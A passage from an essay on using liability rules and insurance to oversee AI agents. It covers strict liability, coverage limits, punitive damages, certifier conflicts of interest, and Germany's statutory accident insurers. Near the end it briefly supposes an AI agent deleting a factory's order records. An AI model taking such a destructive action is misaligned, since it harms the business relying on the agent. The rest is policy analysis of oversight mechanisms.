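Strict liability would spare victims from proving what a careful company would have done, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months. It would also give insurers a reason to reduce all the harm the rule covers, including accidents that no court would call negligent. Compulsory insurance would extend insurers' oversight to startups with few assets.

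The amount of compulsory cover matters as much as the duty to buy it. If the law requires $1 million of cover and an accident could do $50 million of harm, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $49 million. Trout therefore argues for a narrow mandate rather than a broad one with low coverage limits. It would make the few leading AI developers insure against catastrophes, bar them from relying on captive insurers they own outright, and encourage them to form a specialised insurer.

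He also thinks insurance works best when the law makes one company liable, whoever was at fault. This would spare insurers long disputes like those that followed Wanda Holbrook's death. But a business protected from liability would have less reason to limit its agent's permissions, even though it is often the only company that can.

Punitive damages are meant to address disasters too large for anyone to pay for. According to an essay in Noema, once a disaster would bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, a larger one would cost the company nothing more. Courts could use punitive damages to punish companies for smaller accidents that come from the same dangerous conduct.

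Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of a $10 million accident and a 0.001% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and the developer and its insurers could pay at most $50 billion. The harm that nobody would pay for is:

0.00001 × $950 billion = $9.5 million a year.

To charge the developer for this through the smaller accidents, a court would have to add $950 million ($9.5 million ÷ 0.01) to each $10 million award. That is 95 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above single-digit multiples would be constitutional. The sum also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the true chance of disaster were a tenth as high, the right addition would be $95 million. Some states also prohibit insurance for punitive damages, so the threat of them there would affect the developer directly rather than through an insurer.

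Compulsory insurance becomes a ban if no insurer will sell the required cover, as airlines found when terrorism cover disappeared in 2001. A ban may be right for an agent that could cause a catastrophe, but a legislature ought to choose it openly. For an ordinary refund agent, it would block a useful product because insurers lack claims data.

Schwarcz and Wolff are more sceptical of the whole approach and draw their argument from cybersecurity, where the fear of lawsuits has led lawyers to restrict what investigators write down. Stricter liability for AI could make companies more secretive. The EU's disclosure rules reduce that danger, since a company that withholds evidence can lose its case as a result. Trout and colleagues want governments to change court discovery rules so that companies have less to fear from a frank investigation.

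Liability also gives developers little reason to fund safety research that helps all of them. A supporter of AI liability writing for the Institute for Law & AI concedes that liability can't solve this problem alone, because the company that pays for the research captures only part of the benefit. Insurers can do some of this research, just as car insurers studied headlight design. Another of the institute's posts explains that an insurer with more predictable losses can hold less capital, which is a further reason to pay for such research. But each insurer would prefer that a competitor paid.

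### Conflicts of interest

One argument for using insurers to oversee AI agents is that private certifiers can have a conflict of interest. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot that lets the state approve up to five independent organisations to verify AI systems. Their certificates would help companies in court without shielding them entirely. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under such schemes developers would usually choose and pay their certifier, so lenient certifiers would win more business. It proposes compulsory insurance instead.

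Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms in Britain alone already sell assessments of AI, few if any of them officially accredited to do so. An insurer stands to lose more from a bad assessment than these firms do, but only if it keeps enough of the risk.

Suppose a certifier earns a $30,000 fee from each customer and also insures part of the risk. If it passes a customer that should have failed, expected claims rise by $200,000. A certifier that bears 5% of claims loses $10,000 on average and still comes out $20,000 ahead, while one that bears 25% loses $50,000, which is more than the fee. The certifier breaks even at 15%, so a buyer deciding whether to trust a combined certifier and insurer should ask what share of each claim it pays.

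AIUC, which wrote the AIUC-1 standard, also has ties to organisations that study AI risk. Trout, Dattani and Kvist disclose in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Rajiv Dattani, an AIUC co-founder, sits on the board of the AI evaluator METR, and that Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety. Some of the same people therefore influence the research, the standard and the sale of cover. This doesn't show that anyone's judgement is biased, and the founders may have learned a good deal from serving on these boards.

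Insurers that avoid this conflict may still compete by requiring fewer precautions. If one insurer requires human approval that costs a business $100,000 a year, the business may prefer a rival that accepts a signed form. Cyber insurers relaxed their questions in the same way until ransomware losses rose. A legal minimum for logs and permission limits would stop insurers from undercutting one another on those requirements, but it would also write into law precautions that may soon be out of date.

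Exclusions weaken oversight more because they remove the insurer's financial stake altogether. An insurer that uses Berkley's absolute AI exclusion has little reason to ask how a customer's agents work, except to confirm that it won't have to pay. If most insurers exclude failures of a shared model, few will have reason to examine the accidents with the most victims. The exclusion can still be sensible for an individual insurer, because one such failure could ruin it.

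The logs an insurer demands can help it prevent accidents, but they can also help it refuse claims. Trout and colleagues point out that an insurer can't enforce an exclusion for model failures without records that separate the model's errors from the customer's. A policyholder who expects a refusal will want to record as little as possible.

### An insurer that companies can't leave

Germany's statutory accident insurers, which paid for the research on cobot pain limits, have powers that commercial insurers lack. Book VII of the German Social Code sets out what the statutory insurers must cover and how they may enforce their rules.

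| | Commercial insurer | German statutory accident insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Businesses choose the insurer and can usually leave | The law assigns each employer to an insurer |
| Refusal | The insurer can turn a business down | The insurer must cover every employer assigned to it |
| Access | Whatever the contract allows | Inspectors may enter workplaces during working hours |
| Enforcement | Price, conditions and the threat of losing cover | Binding orders, and fines of up to €10,000 for breaking certain safety rules |
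| Harm covered | Whatever the policy includes | Accidents at work, accidents on the way there or back, and occupational diseases |

German employers can't switch insurers to escape a strict inspector, so insurers don't need to weaken their rules to keep customers. They also can't exclude dangerous machines from cover, so they pay for the injuries their inspectors fail to prevent. Because each insurer expects to cover the same industry for decades, it can recover the cost of long research projects. Employers fund this through contributions based on their payroll and the danger of their industry, adjusted for their accident record.

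These powers work for injuries because the law can clearly define who belongs to the scheme and what counts as a loss. A statutory insurer for AI agents would need rules for a bank that uses 10,000 agents, a shop that uses one, and a developer abroad. It would also need to decide whether a loss from an agent's bad investment counts as an accident or an ordinary business loss.

Another difficulty is that standards can take years to change. DGUV sent the results of its pendulum tests to the standards committees, but the main robot standard changed only in 2025, about six years after the tests ended. Many AI models are replaced within months. A statutory insurer could issue orders faster than a committee can revise a standard, but its inspectors would need to know which orders to give.

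Trout favours a specialised insurer for major AI developers, ideally a mutual, which would fall between the two systems. With no rival to undercut it, the mutual could refuse to relax its conditions. But the developers would own it and might agree to enforce those conditions leniently on one another. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by giving the mutual's inspectors the power that inspectors have in Germany to enter and give orders, and by letting a public authority see their findings.

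German law already applies to some AI agents. If an agent directs a robot arm in a factory, the statutory insurer would pay for a worker's injury, and its inspector can order changes to the robot cell. The inspector has no authority over the loss if the agent deletes the factory's order records.
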